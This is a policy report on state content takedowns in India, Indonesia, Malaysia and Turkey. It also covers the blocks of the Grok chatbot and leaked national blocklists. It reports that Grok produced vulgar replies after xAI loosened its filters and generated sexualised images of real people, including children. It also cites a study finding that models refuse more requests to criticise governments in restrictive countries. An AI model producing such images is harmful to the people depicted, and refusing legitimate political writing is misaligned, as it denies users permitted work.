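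Section 79 is India's safe harbour rule. Under clause 3(b), a platform loses its protection if the government or a government agency notifies it of unlawful material and it fails to remove the material promptly. Read literally, the clause doesn't let anyone order a removal, and a platform may leave the post up, but it can then be held liable for it in court. In 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A largely because of its safeguards. It also narrowed Section 79(3)(b), so that platforms are required to act only after a court order or an official notification, and only against speech that the constitution allows the state to restrict.

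On 31 October 2023 MeitY issued a memorandum that, in Gupta's account, turned the clause into an independent removal power. Many central agencies and state police forces could now notify platforms directly, without going through the Section 69A committee. Sahyog gave them a common channel from October 2024. It began during the COVID pandemic as a tool to help agencies coordinate, under the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), the Home Ministry's cybercrime unit.

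| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b), through Sahyog |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand removal | MeitY, for the central government | Authorised officers of central agencies, states and police |
| Grounds | Security, public order and a few related grounds | Unlawful content of any kind |
| Check before removal | Committee of civil servants, except in emergencies | None outside the agency that sends the notice |
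| Later review | Committee of senior officials | Senior official of the same government |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to seven years in prison | Loss of safe harbour |

The government has a reasonable argument for a second route. The grounds in Section 69A do not include obscenity, fraud or defamation, so a fake nude or an investment scam doesn't clearly fall under it. A single committee also could not examine every scam in the country. The Pioneer's *Govt cites multi-ministry framework to tackle online child sexual abuse* (2026) reported that a minister told parliament in August 2026 that Sahyog exists to speed up notices about unlawful content, including CSAM.

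But the government did not limit the new route to content the old one left out. Section 79(3)(b) also covers public order and national security, so an official who dislikes a post about a protest can either go through a committee or submit a form. The government has repurposed the law by giving officials wider access to it, without amending the Act.

### From the officer's form to the platform's action

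Suppose a police officer in northern India objects to a video on Instagram.

1. The officer opens a form on Sahyog with some fields already filled in, and adds the address of the video and the law it allegedly breaks.
2. The portal turns the form into a legal notice and delivers it to the platform. Nobody has to tell the person who posted the video.
3. Meta, which owns Instagram, receives the notice through a direct link between its systems and the portal. Meta reportedly processes such notices automatically, without an employee reading them, according to Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*.
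4. The platform usually "geo-blocks" the video. Viewers in India can no longer see it, but it stays visible abroad, as Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) explains.
5. The user gets a notification that mentions a "legal request" or an "automated system". In cases that Indian journalists examined, it did not name the authority or the reason and offered no appeal.

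The government disputes that removals are automated. According to Mishra (2026), in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (a lakh is 100,000), its fact-checking unit replied that Meta's link to the portal dates from 2025, that Meta asked for it and that only authorised officers can start a notice. The 2025 date weakens Iyer's claim that Meta built the link to cope with the three-hour rule, which took effect only in February 2026. The reply doesn't settle whether anyone at Meta reads a notice before the company acts on it, because Meta's systems could still automatically carry out a notice that an officer started.

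The rules require police notices to come from a deputy inspector general or someone more senior, but it is also less clear in practice who is authorised. The freelance journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices through X, one from police in Saharanpur and one from police in Muzaffarnagar. One of his posts showed a Hindu nationalist activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. The police said that the highway video promoted violence. Gupta told Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that inspectors, who rank well below the required level, had sent both notices. When he called senior officers in the two districts, they said they knew nothing about it. If he is right about the ranks, neither notice was valid, and he could find that out only because X had forwarded them.

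The rules require officers to give reasons, but these go to the platform, not the user. In most countries Meta tells users which state authority asked for a restriction, but its *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* lists India among seven exceptions, "primarily due to legal obligations and regulatory considerations". The 2009 confidentiality rule would explain why Meta does not name the authority behind a Section 69A order, but the rule's text does not cover notices under Section 79(3)(b).

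Outsiders see different parts of the system on different platforms. X often tells affected users who requested the removal of their posts, but it doesn't publish removal statistics. Meta publishes totals, but many of the users it restricts never learn who requested the restriction.

Users can still go to court. The Tamil magazine *Ananda Vikatan* got access to its website restored after the Madras High Court intervened. But a student with an Instagram account usually can't hire a lawyer as a magazine can, and suing is even harder if the student doesn't know which of several dozen police forces and ministries to sue. This is why users' right to notice, which a High Court ruled on in October 2026, matters.

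### What the removal figures count

The most widely quoted figures measure different things, and only some come directly from the body that compiled them. MeitY issued about 12,600 blocking orders in 2024 and 24,300 in 2025, up from an average of about 6,000 a year between January 2018 and October 2023. Gupta takes these figures from the Indian Express. He also cites a report that state police sent 2,312 orders to 19 platforms through Sahyog between October 2024 and October 2025.

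Gupta points out that one order routinely lists several addresses, and that some orders exposed by courts or leaks covered hundreds. If the 24,300 figure for 2025 counts orders, the number of posts and accounts blocked that year was much larger. But the government's answers to parliament for the years up to October 2023 counted web addresses, and their yearly average is also close to 6,000. The newer figures may therefore count addresses too, but they show a fourfold rise either way.

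*Cybercrime crackdown* (Ranjan, 2026) reports, citing officials, that government bodies referred 298,000 web addresses to platforms for removal between March and July 2026. States sent 244,000 of them, or 82%, and I4C sent about 51,000.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,600 and 24,300 | 2024 and 2025 | MeitY's own blocking orders, or possibly addresses | Gupta, from the Indian Express |
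| 2,312 | October 2024 to October 2025 | Orders from state police through Sahyog | Gupta, from a press report |
| 298,000 | March to July 2026 | Addresses that all agencies sent to platforms | Officials, in Ranjan |
| 28,000 | January to June 2025 | Items that Meta restricted in India | Meta |
| 41,400 | July to December 2025 | Items that Meta restricted in India | Meta |
| 5.44 million | January to June 2026 | Items that Meta restricted in India | Meta |

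Iyer compares nearly 200,000 removal orders between March and July 2026 with about 2,300 in Sahyog's first year, which probably overstates the growth. The states' 244,000 addresses come to about 48,800 a month, and the 2,312 orders to about 193 a month, a ratio of roughly 250 to 1. But one order can list several addresses. If each early order had listed 20, the real increase would be about thirteenfold, which is still very large for one year. The 20 is a guess, which the government could replace with the true figure.

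Meta's figure rose even faster, to 194 times its level a year earlier. The company's description of what it counts explains much of the increase. The figure covers posts that someone reported as breaking local law and that Meta restricted in one country, even though they do not break its own rules. It excludes everything Meta removes under those rules.

In 2025 Meta mostly restricted items one request at a time. Nation Thailand's *India sets 3-hour deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content* reported that the 28,000 items restricted early that year followed government requests. Meta has since added a note that the law in "limited countries" requires it to restrict content automatically and at scale, which produces much higher numbers. India joined that group by April 2026, according to a Meta source quoted in a report by The Hindu, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders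 cited in *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* (2026).

Meta attributed most of the 5.44 million restrictions to automated compliance, which includes the new duty to block copies of removed posts, and said the number of individual orders had not risen to match (Zahra, 2026, *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*).

The official count supports Meta. Even if all 298,000 addresses had pointed to Facebook and Instagram, they would equal only about 5% of the items Meta restricted, although the two periods overlap by just four months. Iyer concludes that Meta now restricts content proactively, without government orders. That is true of most individual items, but they could be copies of posts that an official ordered removed, or new posts that Meta's software judged to be similar. Zahra's article mentions both copy-blocking and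 "automated detection systems", but doesn't give the number of items each accounts for. Copy-blocking extends an officer's decision, right or wrong, to more posts, while detection systems can restrict posts that no officer has reviewed.

Indonesia is a more extreme case than India. Meta restricted 20.6 million items there in the same six months, and the two countries together accounted for about 96% of its local-law restrictions worldwide.

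### What the removed posts were about

Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, most removals over the past two years have targeted financial fraud, CSAM and offences against women and children. The officials who spoke to Ranjan made a weaker claim, describing these as "major categories" that I4C had found in a two-year analysis, without giving percentages. They said I4C's own 51,000 addresses concerned cyber fraud, critical infrastructure and stock-investment scams. There is no similar description of the 244,000 addresses that came from the states.

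Meta's figures fit the government's description badly. Meta's own rules ban CSAM, non-consensual intimate imagery and scams, so it should remove most such posts everywhere, and those removals don't count towards the 5.44 million. The subjects Meta listed for the restricted items included online gaming, AI depictions of public figures, threats to India's sovereignty, gender-based harassment, and content promoting hostility between communities. Some of these are serious harms, and the harassment overlaps with the government's list, but posts criticising a politician can easily be placed in the other categories.

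The opposing evidence comes from the Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in), a digital rights group. According to Surya and Usmani, its analysis found that most of the content that disappeared after the "Gen Z" protests of 2026 was political. The protests grew out of the Chief Justice's remark in May comparing unemployed young people to cockroaches. Young Indians responded with the satirical Cockroach Janta Party, which began as an Instagram page and soon had more followers there than any of India's political parties. The education minister resigned on 25 July after nationwide demonstrations over a leaked exam paper.

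SFLC.in records individual restricted posts on a public tracker. In a letter to Meta, SFLC.in (2026) attached a list of verified protest-related removals since 20 July. Its *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) reproduced posts that users had lost during the next round of protests, in October, over changes to the electoral rolls. Iyer reports that the tracker had more than 200 such posts by mid-October.

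This method can show that political posts disappeared and what they contained, which no official figure does. It can't show what share of all removals is political, because SFLC.in looks at posts connected with protests, which are likely to be political regardless of what else the police ask platforms to remove. People running investment scams are also unlikely to complain to a digital rights group when their posts are taken down.

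Both claims can therefore be true. If 99% of the 298,000 addresses were scams, abuse images and similar material, the remaining 1% would still be nearly 3,000 addresses in five months, enough to include every prominent critic of the government several times over. Turkey's figures similarly include a huge number of betting sites and a small number of opposition accounts.

The government could settle the question by publishing the number of notices by agency and legal ground. Journalists have tried to get such information, but a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and only one of the Delhi police stations that Surya and Usmani's publications contacted replied.

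### Satire, news and opposition posts

In March 2026 a college student posted a reel about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's opening of an airport at Jewar, near Delhi. She said her college had herded students to the event by promising "free attendance" for missed classes, and that they had been stuck in traffic and heat and given some biscuits. Two days after the opening, MeitY had the reel withheld in India under Section 69A, according to Gupta. The section allows blocking on grounds such as defence and public order, and it is hard to see how the reel threatened any of them. The order is secret, so the public doesn't know what reasons MeitY gave.

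Gupta also lists as targets the cartoonist Satish Acharya, the parody accounts @DrNimoYadav and @Nehr_who, and the Congress politician Saral Patel. He represents @Nehr_who and Patel in court. He does not specify which legal route officials used in each case, but he says the 2,312 Sahyog orders from the portal's first year affected parody accounts, journalists and opposition figures.

The opposition's complaints focus on Meta. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, reported in August that the Aam Aadmi Party and the youth wing of Congress had complained about repeated removals of their Instagram posts. Instagram had also made the Cockroach Janta Party's account temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on 20 July. The party's founder blamed Modi personally, but the only evidence he showed was a screenshot that mentioned a "legal request". Meta has described at least some of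 the prominent restrictions as operational errors, according to The Wire. That explanation is plausible for a system that hides millions of items automatically, but the people affected cannot check it.

One case connects the law on fakes directly to party politics. Congress posted two AI-generated videos showing Modi with the industrialist Gautam Adani, and Delhi Police sent Meta notices against them. Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India* reported that Meta found no violation of its rules, but openly said it restricted the videos in India because it could have lost its safe harbour by refusing. The section on deadlines describes the same calculation.

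Even before the 2026 rules on synthetic media, Meta restricted more than 22,000 items in India in the second half of 2025 in response to court orders about AI-generated content depicting local politicians, according to its country page, *India*. That was over half of its Indian total for the period. Police submitted these orders to Meta, but a court had issued them, whereas Sahyog notices do not need a court's approval. Some of the posts may well have been fakes designed to mislead voters, but Meta doesn't say how many were satire.

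News reports have also disappeared. Reporters Without Borders objected when a video by the Environmental Reporting Collective about land set aside for a data centre vanished from Instagram on government orders. In October 2026 a reel by the news outlet Mathrubhumi showed a woman at a protest clinging to a pole while police tried to detain her. Instagram restricted the reel in India the day after the protest, when it had more than 11 million views.

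When this happens, large outlets can still publish on their own websites, but freelance journalists often can't. SFLC.in's *Censorship by Uncertainty* (2026) argues that small newsrooms turned to social media because advertisers and corporate owners had too much influence over traditional outlets.

Section 69A has also been used for mass blocking. India carried out armed strikes on Pakistan after a terrorist attack killed 26 civilians in Pahalgam, Kashmir, in April 2025. On 8 May, X disclosed that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in the country, often without citing a particular post. They included Kashmiri news outlets, an editor at the Indian Express and, for a time, the main Reuters account. Some emergency blocking is defensible during an armed conflict, when false reports can get people killed. But orders that cover 8,000 accounts and cite few posts can't have rested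 on a judgement about each account, and the committee procedure evidently didn't prevent them.

Some of the latest requests targeted those who document removals. On 3 November 2026, SFLC.in learned from X that Delhi Police, which answers to the central Home Ministry, had asked for 42 web addresses to be removed. They belonged to SFLC.in, the Internet Freedom Foundation (which Gupta founded), the X account @geoblockedindia and others. Several were posts documenting legal notices and earlier removals. *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (York, 2026) reports that the police cited hate speech, defamation of the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, and safety and security.

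The police may have had an arguable reason for some of the 42. SFLC.in reproduces removed posts in full to document them, so a page that records the removal of hate speech can contain that hate speech. A request to remove such a page would treat the evidence of a removal as a new offence. If platforms grant requests like these, the only public evidence about what Sahyog removes will shrink, and the government's unsupported statement about fraud and child abuse will be harder to check.

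Officials have also started to press platforms about how they recommend posts that stay up. On 10 October, the day of the Delhi protest, MeitY asked Meta to ensure its recommendation algorithms did not expose users disproportionately to "a single or limited set of narratives". Such an advisory is not an order, but under draft amendments from March and April 2026, platforms that ignored MeitY's advisories would risk losing their legal protection, according to Gupta.

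### The forged court order

The Department of Telecommunications directed internet providers to block 95 websites, apparently because of a forged order attributed to the Allahabad High Court. When the court's administration discovered the forgery, it complained to the police, who opened a case against unknown persons in early November 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Fake Allahabad High Court Order Cited In Centre's Takedown Directive* (2026).

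This case did not involve Sahyog, and nothing about it suggests that the government knew the order was fake. But it bears on the best argument for very short deadlines, that a court or a responsible officer has already examined the material. Internet providers had no reason to doubt a directive from the department that licenses them. The department evidently didn't ask the court whether the document was real, though a phone call to the court registry would probably have settled it.

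The same weakness could affect platforms, since Meta's 22,000 restrictions of AI content about politicians also depended on court orders that reached it through the police. A company with three hours to act has little time to check whether an order is genuine, and an automated system would have to rely on the sender. Someone with no influence over the government could therefore silence a critic with a convincing forgery.

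### The challenge by X and the Supreme Court's stay

X Corp, which runs X, challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that Section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its protection, and gives officers no power to issue blocking orders. It said such orders can be issued only under Section 69A, with the safeguards in the 2009 rules. Justice M Nagaprasanna dismissed the case in September 2025.

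The judge held that a foreign company could not invoke the constitution's guarantee of free speech because it protects only citizens. He ruled that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 rules and did not govern those of 2021. He also found that social media needs regulation, especially to protect women, and could not be left in "anarchic freedom". He held that Sahyog served the public good, and pointed out that X accepted removal duties under the Take It Down Act in the United States while resisting them in India.

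The court's reasoning about citizens defeats X's free-speech claim but leaves open whether Sahyog violates the rights of people whose posts are removed. An Indian author could bring the same complaint without facing that obstacle. The court's treatment of *Shreya Singhal* is also open to objection, because in that case the Supreme Court interpreted Section 79(3)(b) itself as well as the 2011 rules, and parliament has not changed the section since.

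The comparison with the American law is the weakest part of the ruling. Under the Take It Down Act, the person in an intimate image asks for its removal, whereas a police officer can send a Sahyog notice about anything the officer considers unlawful. X could consistently accept the American law and oppose Sahyog. For at least one judge, a law against non-consensual imagery helped to justify a much broader power in another country.

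X and DigiPub News India Foundation, an association of digital news publishers, both appealed to a larger bench of the same court, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. In February 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani asked the Bombay High Court to have Sahyog disabled and dismantled. They also challenged the amended rule 3(1)(d), which covers official notices. As Indian citizens, they could rely on the guarantee that X could not.

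Neither court has decided these cases. The central government asked the Supreme Court to take over all four, and on 22 July the Supreme Court stayed the proceedings in Karnataka and Bombay while it considered the request. Moving them makes sense because two High Courts could otherwise reach opposite conclusions about a national portal. In July, the Bombay High Court gave the government more time to reply to Kamra and Jagtiani. It adjourned their petitions indefinitely on 11 September, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

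The stay pauses the lawsuits, but the portal is still running. When Delhi Police sent its requests against SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation in November, the only full ruling on Sahyog was still the one against X.

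## Blocking a whole AI service

Sahyog notices target existing posts, but a chatbot writes its answers on request, so a government that objects to them has to act against past answers one by one, press the company to change the chatbot, or block it. Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia have tried these methods on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into X. Turkey acted over insults to its president and to religion, while Indonesia and Malaysia acted over sexual images of women and children.

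### What officials can reach

Grok replies publicly on X when someone mentions its account, and it also answers users in private chats inside X and on its own website and app. A public reply is a post with its own address, so X can delete it or hide it in one country. A private answer has no public address, and usually only the user sees it.

Suppose a court orders X to hide a Grok reply about a minister's university degree. If another user then asks the same question, Grok writes a new reply, with different wording and a new address, which the order doesn't cover. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* pointed out that blocking Grok's whole X account would stop the public replies but not the chat inside X. Internet providers can block Grok's website, but they would struggle to block the chat inside X without blocking the rest of X.

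Only xAI can change what Grok will answer, so blocking Grok, or threatening to, is mostly a way to make the company do so.

### Turkey's order over insults

In early July 2025 xAI loosened Grok's filters on politically sensitive subjects, and users got it to write vulgar replies about President Erdoğan, Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. According to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*, a court ordered a nationwide ban, but nobody carried it out. On 9 July an Ankara judge blocked 50 of Grok's posts under Article 8/A, the national security and public order clause of Law 5651. The Freedom of Expression Association reports that the judge treated the posts as insults to the president and denigration of religious values.

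X deleted some of the posts and hid the rest in Turkey. Grok itself remained available, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) confirmed this a few days later. The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said a complete ban was still possible and that officials were talking to X, according to Zartonk Media (2025).

xAI later reversed the filter change. It is hard to credit Turkey with this, because Grok had also drawn complaints about antisemitic replies and praise for Adolf Hitler, as Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) noted. xAI had good reason to restore the filters without a Turkish court.

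Some of the 50 posts were probably abuse, and many countries would tolerate their removal. But the offence of insulting the president covers more than abuse. In the same month, Global Voices reported, a Turkish court fined the investigative journalist Furkan Karabay for posts it found insulting to Erdoğan.

### Indonesia and Malaysia cut Grok off

In December 2025 Grok began to produce sexualised images of real people. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) describes how a user could upload someone's photograph and have Grok replace the person's clothes with a transparent or skimpy bikini. On 2 January 2026 Reuters counted 102 attempts to do this within ten minutes. The Internet Watch Foundation found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that offenders had apparently made with Grok.

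On 7 January Alexander Sabar, who heads digital monitoring at Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), said that Grok had no specific safeguard against turning private photographs into pornography (Mediana 2026, *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?*). Three days later the ministry blocked Grok on its own authority, relying on Article 9 of Regulation 5/2020, which bars online services from containing, facilitating or distributing prohibited material. Because the article covers facilitating, the ministry need only show that Grok helps to make a banned image, not that it stores one.

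The minister, Meutya Hafid, did not say which Grok services the block covered or when it would end. Ashri (2026) wrote in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* that two days later a reporter for the newspaper Kompas could still use Grok on its own website and on X, while many X users complained that their direct messages had stopped working.

Malaysia's regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding safeguards against images that could break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which bans obscene and other offensive content online. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reported that MCMC blocked Grok on 11 January because user reports did not address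 the risks in the tool's design. Bernama (2026) reported that MCMC called the block precautionary and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place.

On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people. It also limited image creation and editing through Grok's X account to paying subscribers, according to LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). MCMC met X a week later and lifted the block on 23 January. MCMC relied on X's "clarifications and initial confirmations" and promised to keep monitoring, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*.

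Indonesia waited until 1 February to let Grok reopen, after X had sent the minister a letter. X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. Sabar said the ministry would check each promise and could block Grok again, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

| | Turkey | Indonesia | Malaysia |
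|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religion | Sexual deepfakes of women and children | Sexual deepfakes of women and children |
| Legal basis | Article 8/A, Law 5651 | Article 9, Regulation 5/2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act, including Section 233 |
| Who decided | A judge, in a case brought by prosecutors | The ministry | The regulator |
| What they restricted | 50 posts | Grok as a whole | Grok as a whole |
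| Duration | No reported end | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | 11 to 23 January 2026 |
| What the company did | Deleted or hid the posts, reversed a filter change | Restricted image tools, sent written promises | Restricted image tools, confirmed safeguards |
| What ended it | Nothing reported | X's letter | A meeting and X's confirmation |

### Whether the response to the images was proportionate

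Musk called the blocks an attack on free speech. DiResta and Szóka argue that such language hides who is responsible for the harm. They are right about the images themselves, because preventing a chatbot from digitally undressing strangers doesn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion.

The stronger objection is that users also lost Grok's ordinary text answers. Suspending only the image tools would have been enough, but xAI controlled those, and Malaysia asked for safeguards twice before blocking anything. India's response was milder. After its IT ministry warned X, the company accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and promised to follow Indian law, according to government sources cited in LexisNexis' *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

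India's result suggests that a government could get promises from X without blocking Grok. But X announced its main changes three days later, after two countries had blocked Grok and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Any of these actions could have prompted the changes, so India may have benefited from pressure from other governments.

Malaysia's block was proportionate. The regulator gave notice, identified the fault, stated what would end the block and lifted it after 12 days. Indonesia's block was justified at the start, and local experts interviewed by Ashri supported it, but the ministry left its scope unclear and kept it in place for 18 days after X had announced its changes. Mediana points out that Indonesia could also have used its laws on sexual violence, electronic information and personal data against X or the people who made the images. But prosecutions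 would have taken months, and Grok would have kept producing images in the meantime.

One Indonesian argument for acting could justify much broader blocks. Ardi Sutedja, who founded the Indonesia Cyber Security Forum, told Kompas that faked photographs of officials and religious leaders could cause social conflict and political instability. Some fakes may do so, but a ministry that accepted this reasoning could block a chatbot to protect officials from ridicule as well as to protect women from abuse.

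### Indonesia's powers over platforms

Regulation 5/2020 applies to social networks as well as chatbots. A platform normally has 24 hours to remove prohibited content after an official request, and four hours if the ministry considers the matter urgent. Since 2025 Komdigi has sent orders to social networks through an electronic system called SAMAN, which adds warnings and fines for late removal before the ministry resorts to a block.

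Meta's *Indonesia*, a country page that runs to the end of 2025, counts over 27 million restricted items and attributes the "vast majority" to gambling laws. The 20.6 million restrictions of early 2026 were probably also mostly for gambling, though the page doesn't yet cover that period. As in India, even a tiny political share of a total that size would be thousands of posts.

In March 2026 Hafid made an unannounced visit to Meta's Jakarta office and complained that the company had complied with only 28.47% of official notices, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt confronts Meta over compliance* (2026). The minister's complaint covered disinformation, slander and hate speech as well as gambling, but a single compliance rate doesn't distinguish between them. Meta probably broke a clear rule if it left up a betting advertisement, but it may have been right to leave up alleged slander of an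 official.

The ministry has also used its power over platforms in connection with protests. During the anti-government demonstrations of August 2025, TikTok switched off live-streaming in Indonesia for several days and called the decision voluntary. In October, Komdigi suspended TikTok's registration as an online service because the company had not handed over full data on the live streams, which officials said they suspected gambling accounts had used to make money. TikTok supplied the data, and the ministry lifted the suspension within days. The dispute was not about removing content, but it shows how a concern about gambling can give the state access to data about a protest.

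The best evidence of political removals comes from the digital rights group SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi. By 8 November 2026 they had recorded 127 restricted or removed social media posts, up from 73 two months earlier, and attributed 94 to Komdigi's requests, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026; details in the Chinese version, *印尼社群內容下架的監測統計與通訊部的回應*, 2026). Of these posts, 32 criticised the president, another 32 criticised officials and the government, and 13 concerned forest fires. Users who had criticised the president's slow response to the fires or mourned the animals that died in them received notices from X citing a Komdigi request.

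The two groups also found a newer method, in which Threads, Meta's text-based network, repeatedly limited one user's posts about the fires to adults. The groups suspect, but have not proved, that the legal basis was PP Tunas, Indonesia's regulation on protecting children online. Meta could instead have applied the limit under its own rules. If the groups are right, a child-protection rule reduced the audience for criticism of the government's handling of a disaster without anyone deleting a post.

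The count depends on people reporting their own cases, so it doesn't measure what share of Komdigi's requests is political. On 13 November a ministry official said the ministry couldn't tell which cases made up the 94 and that its total might be higher or lower. The official said the ministry would open its records for comparison and acknowledged that reviewers could make mistakes. In September the Constitutional Court required the government to give notice before cutting off access. In November the ministry was preparing a public notice system but had not announced a date.

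### Malaysia's licences

Since January 2025 Malaysia has required social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country to hold a licence from MCMC. The government presented the scheme as protection against scams, cyberbullying and sexual crimes against children. Critics say companies that depend on MCMC for a licence will find it harder to refuse its requests about political posts, even without a formal order.

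Malaysian prosecutors have already used Section 233, the provision that MCMC cited against Grok, against public criticism. In 2021 they charged the refugee activist Heidy Quah under it over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre. Unlike in Russia, the broad speech law came first, and MCMC later applied it to AI-generated abuse images. Using it for a good purpose may make it harder for critics to have it narrowed.

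### Political answers since then

Judges in Turkey have since blocked Grok's replies about officials. The press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted identified at least 12 such posts, separate from the 50 posts of July 2025, blocked on national security and public order grounds in four cases, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*.

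- In February 2025 courts blocked four posts about claims that a deputy minister's relative had got a civil service job without the required exam.
- In December 2025 they blocked three posts about alleged stock market manipulation involving the deputy culture minister, Batuhan Mumcu.
- In March 2026 they blocked three posts about an academic appointment at a university named after Erdoğan.
- In August 2026 they blocked two posts about alleged fake diplomas from a university linked to the wife of a lawmaker allied with the government.

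The first case was political and came five months before the order over insults. Turkish courts treated Grok's replies like any other post. The December order covered them along with 177 news reports and social media posts on the same allegations, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. The replies repeated or summarised claims already in the press, some of which may be false. But a false claim about a deputy minister's investments should be dealt with through a defamation suit rather than national security law.

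In September 2025 Turkish courts also ordered blocks on the entire X accounts of Grok and Ask Perplexity, a rival AI service. X had hidden hundreds of opposition accounts that spring, but it did not hide these two, according to the Freedom of Expression Association, so it could evidently choose to refuse an order.

There is no reported case of Indonesia or Malaysia blocking a chatbot over political answers since they reopened Grok. Both can still do so, and Indonesia's regulation does not limit blocks to sexual images.

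A government that persuades a company to alter its model leaves less evidence than one that orders a block. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a paper from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers asked ten commercial models from five companies, not including xAI, to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict speech and 14% of requests about places that do not. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws do not apply.

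The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. Caution about users' safety may explain part of the gap, since models that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often cited legal and physical risks. The Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests that affect what their models write. Without access to these requests, outsiders can't tell whether Turkey's talks with X in July 2025 changed anything in Grok beyond the filters.

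## Whether the tools cause the censorship

Turkish judges blocked Grok's replies about officials under a clause they were already using against news reports. The clause made the blocks easy, but a government that wants to silence critics may well find another way without such a clause.

1. Building a removal tool lowers the cost of later censorship.
2. Hybrid regimes censor by whatever means are cheapest.
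3. Spreading the tools therefore spreads censorship.

The conclusion that these tools increase censorship depends on an unstated assumption that easier removal adds to other kinds of censorship rather than replacing them. If a government hides a post when it would otherwise have arrested the person who wrote it, the tool has changed the form of censorship and perhaps made it milder. There is good evidence that the tools make removal easier, but less on how governments choose between removal and arrest. Governments that claim to have copied foreign laws have often used those laws to justify powers they already had.

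### Britain's abuse filter and copyright

Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, predicted that once platforms could filter speech, governments everywhere would want to use the filters, including to enforce Saudi blasphemy laws and Thai laws against insulting the king. Mchangama and Fiss (2019) quote her prediction in *The Digital Berlin Wall*, a study of laws resembling Germany's NetzDG.

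In Britain, a system for blocking abuse images helped persuade a court to order the blocking of other sites. In 2004 the telecoms company BT began to block addresses on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of abuse images, using a system called Cleanfeed. No law required this, and most other large providers followed. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. Mr Justice Arnold agreed. One of his reasons was that BT already had the technology and used it for another purpose, and BT did not claim that the cost would be excessive. In 2014 he extended blocking to sites selling counterfeit goods, although parliament had passed no specific rule on blocking them.

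This is unusually direct evidence, because a judge cited the tool's existence as a reason to use it again. But the power to order copyright blocks came from a 2003 provision based on an EU directive. British courts might have ordered the blocks without Cleanfeed, though probably later and at greater expense.

Britain's extension of blocking also stopped at commercial wrongs. Rights holders must apply to a court for an order, and the judgments are public. The closest Britain has come to political blocking was in 2022, when ministers used sanctions law to make internet providers block the websites of Russian state broadcasters. They did this through a published regulation, without using the abuse-image list.

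### Three leaked blocklists

Leaks make it possible to compare secret lists under different governments. In December 2008 and March 2009, WikiLeaks published lists that it attributed to the authorities in Denmark, Thailand and Australia.

| | Denmark | Australia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 3,863 | About 2,400 | 1,203 |
| Who compiled it | Police, with a children's charity | Media regulator | Communications ministry |
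| Main content | Sites the police had classed as child abuse material | About half abuse material, the rest mixed | Pages accused of insulting the monarchy |
| Use | Providers blocked the sites | Makers of optional filters received the list | Providers blocked the sites |

Denmark's list stayed limited to abuse imagery, although the police made mistakes. In 2012 an error cut off one Danish provider's customers from about 8,000 lawful sites, including Google and Facebook, for a few hours. Danish courts also ordered providers to block the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in 2008, so Britain was not the only country where blocking spread to copyright.

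Australian reporters found poker sites, legal pornography, pages about euthanasia and a dentist's website on the leaked list. The communications minister replied that it was not the regulator's list, which had 1,061 entries on that date. The regulator had, however, listed an anti-abortion page with pictures of aborted foetuses after a member of the public complained. The regulator's list covered whatever Australian classification rules banned, which was much more than abuse images. In 2012, after years of public opposition, the government dropped its plan to make filtering compulsory.

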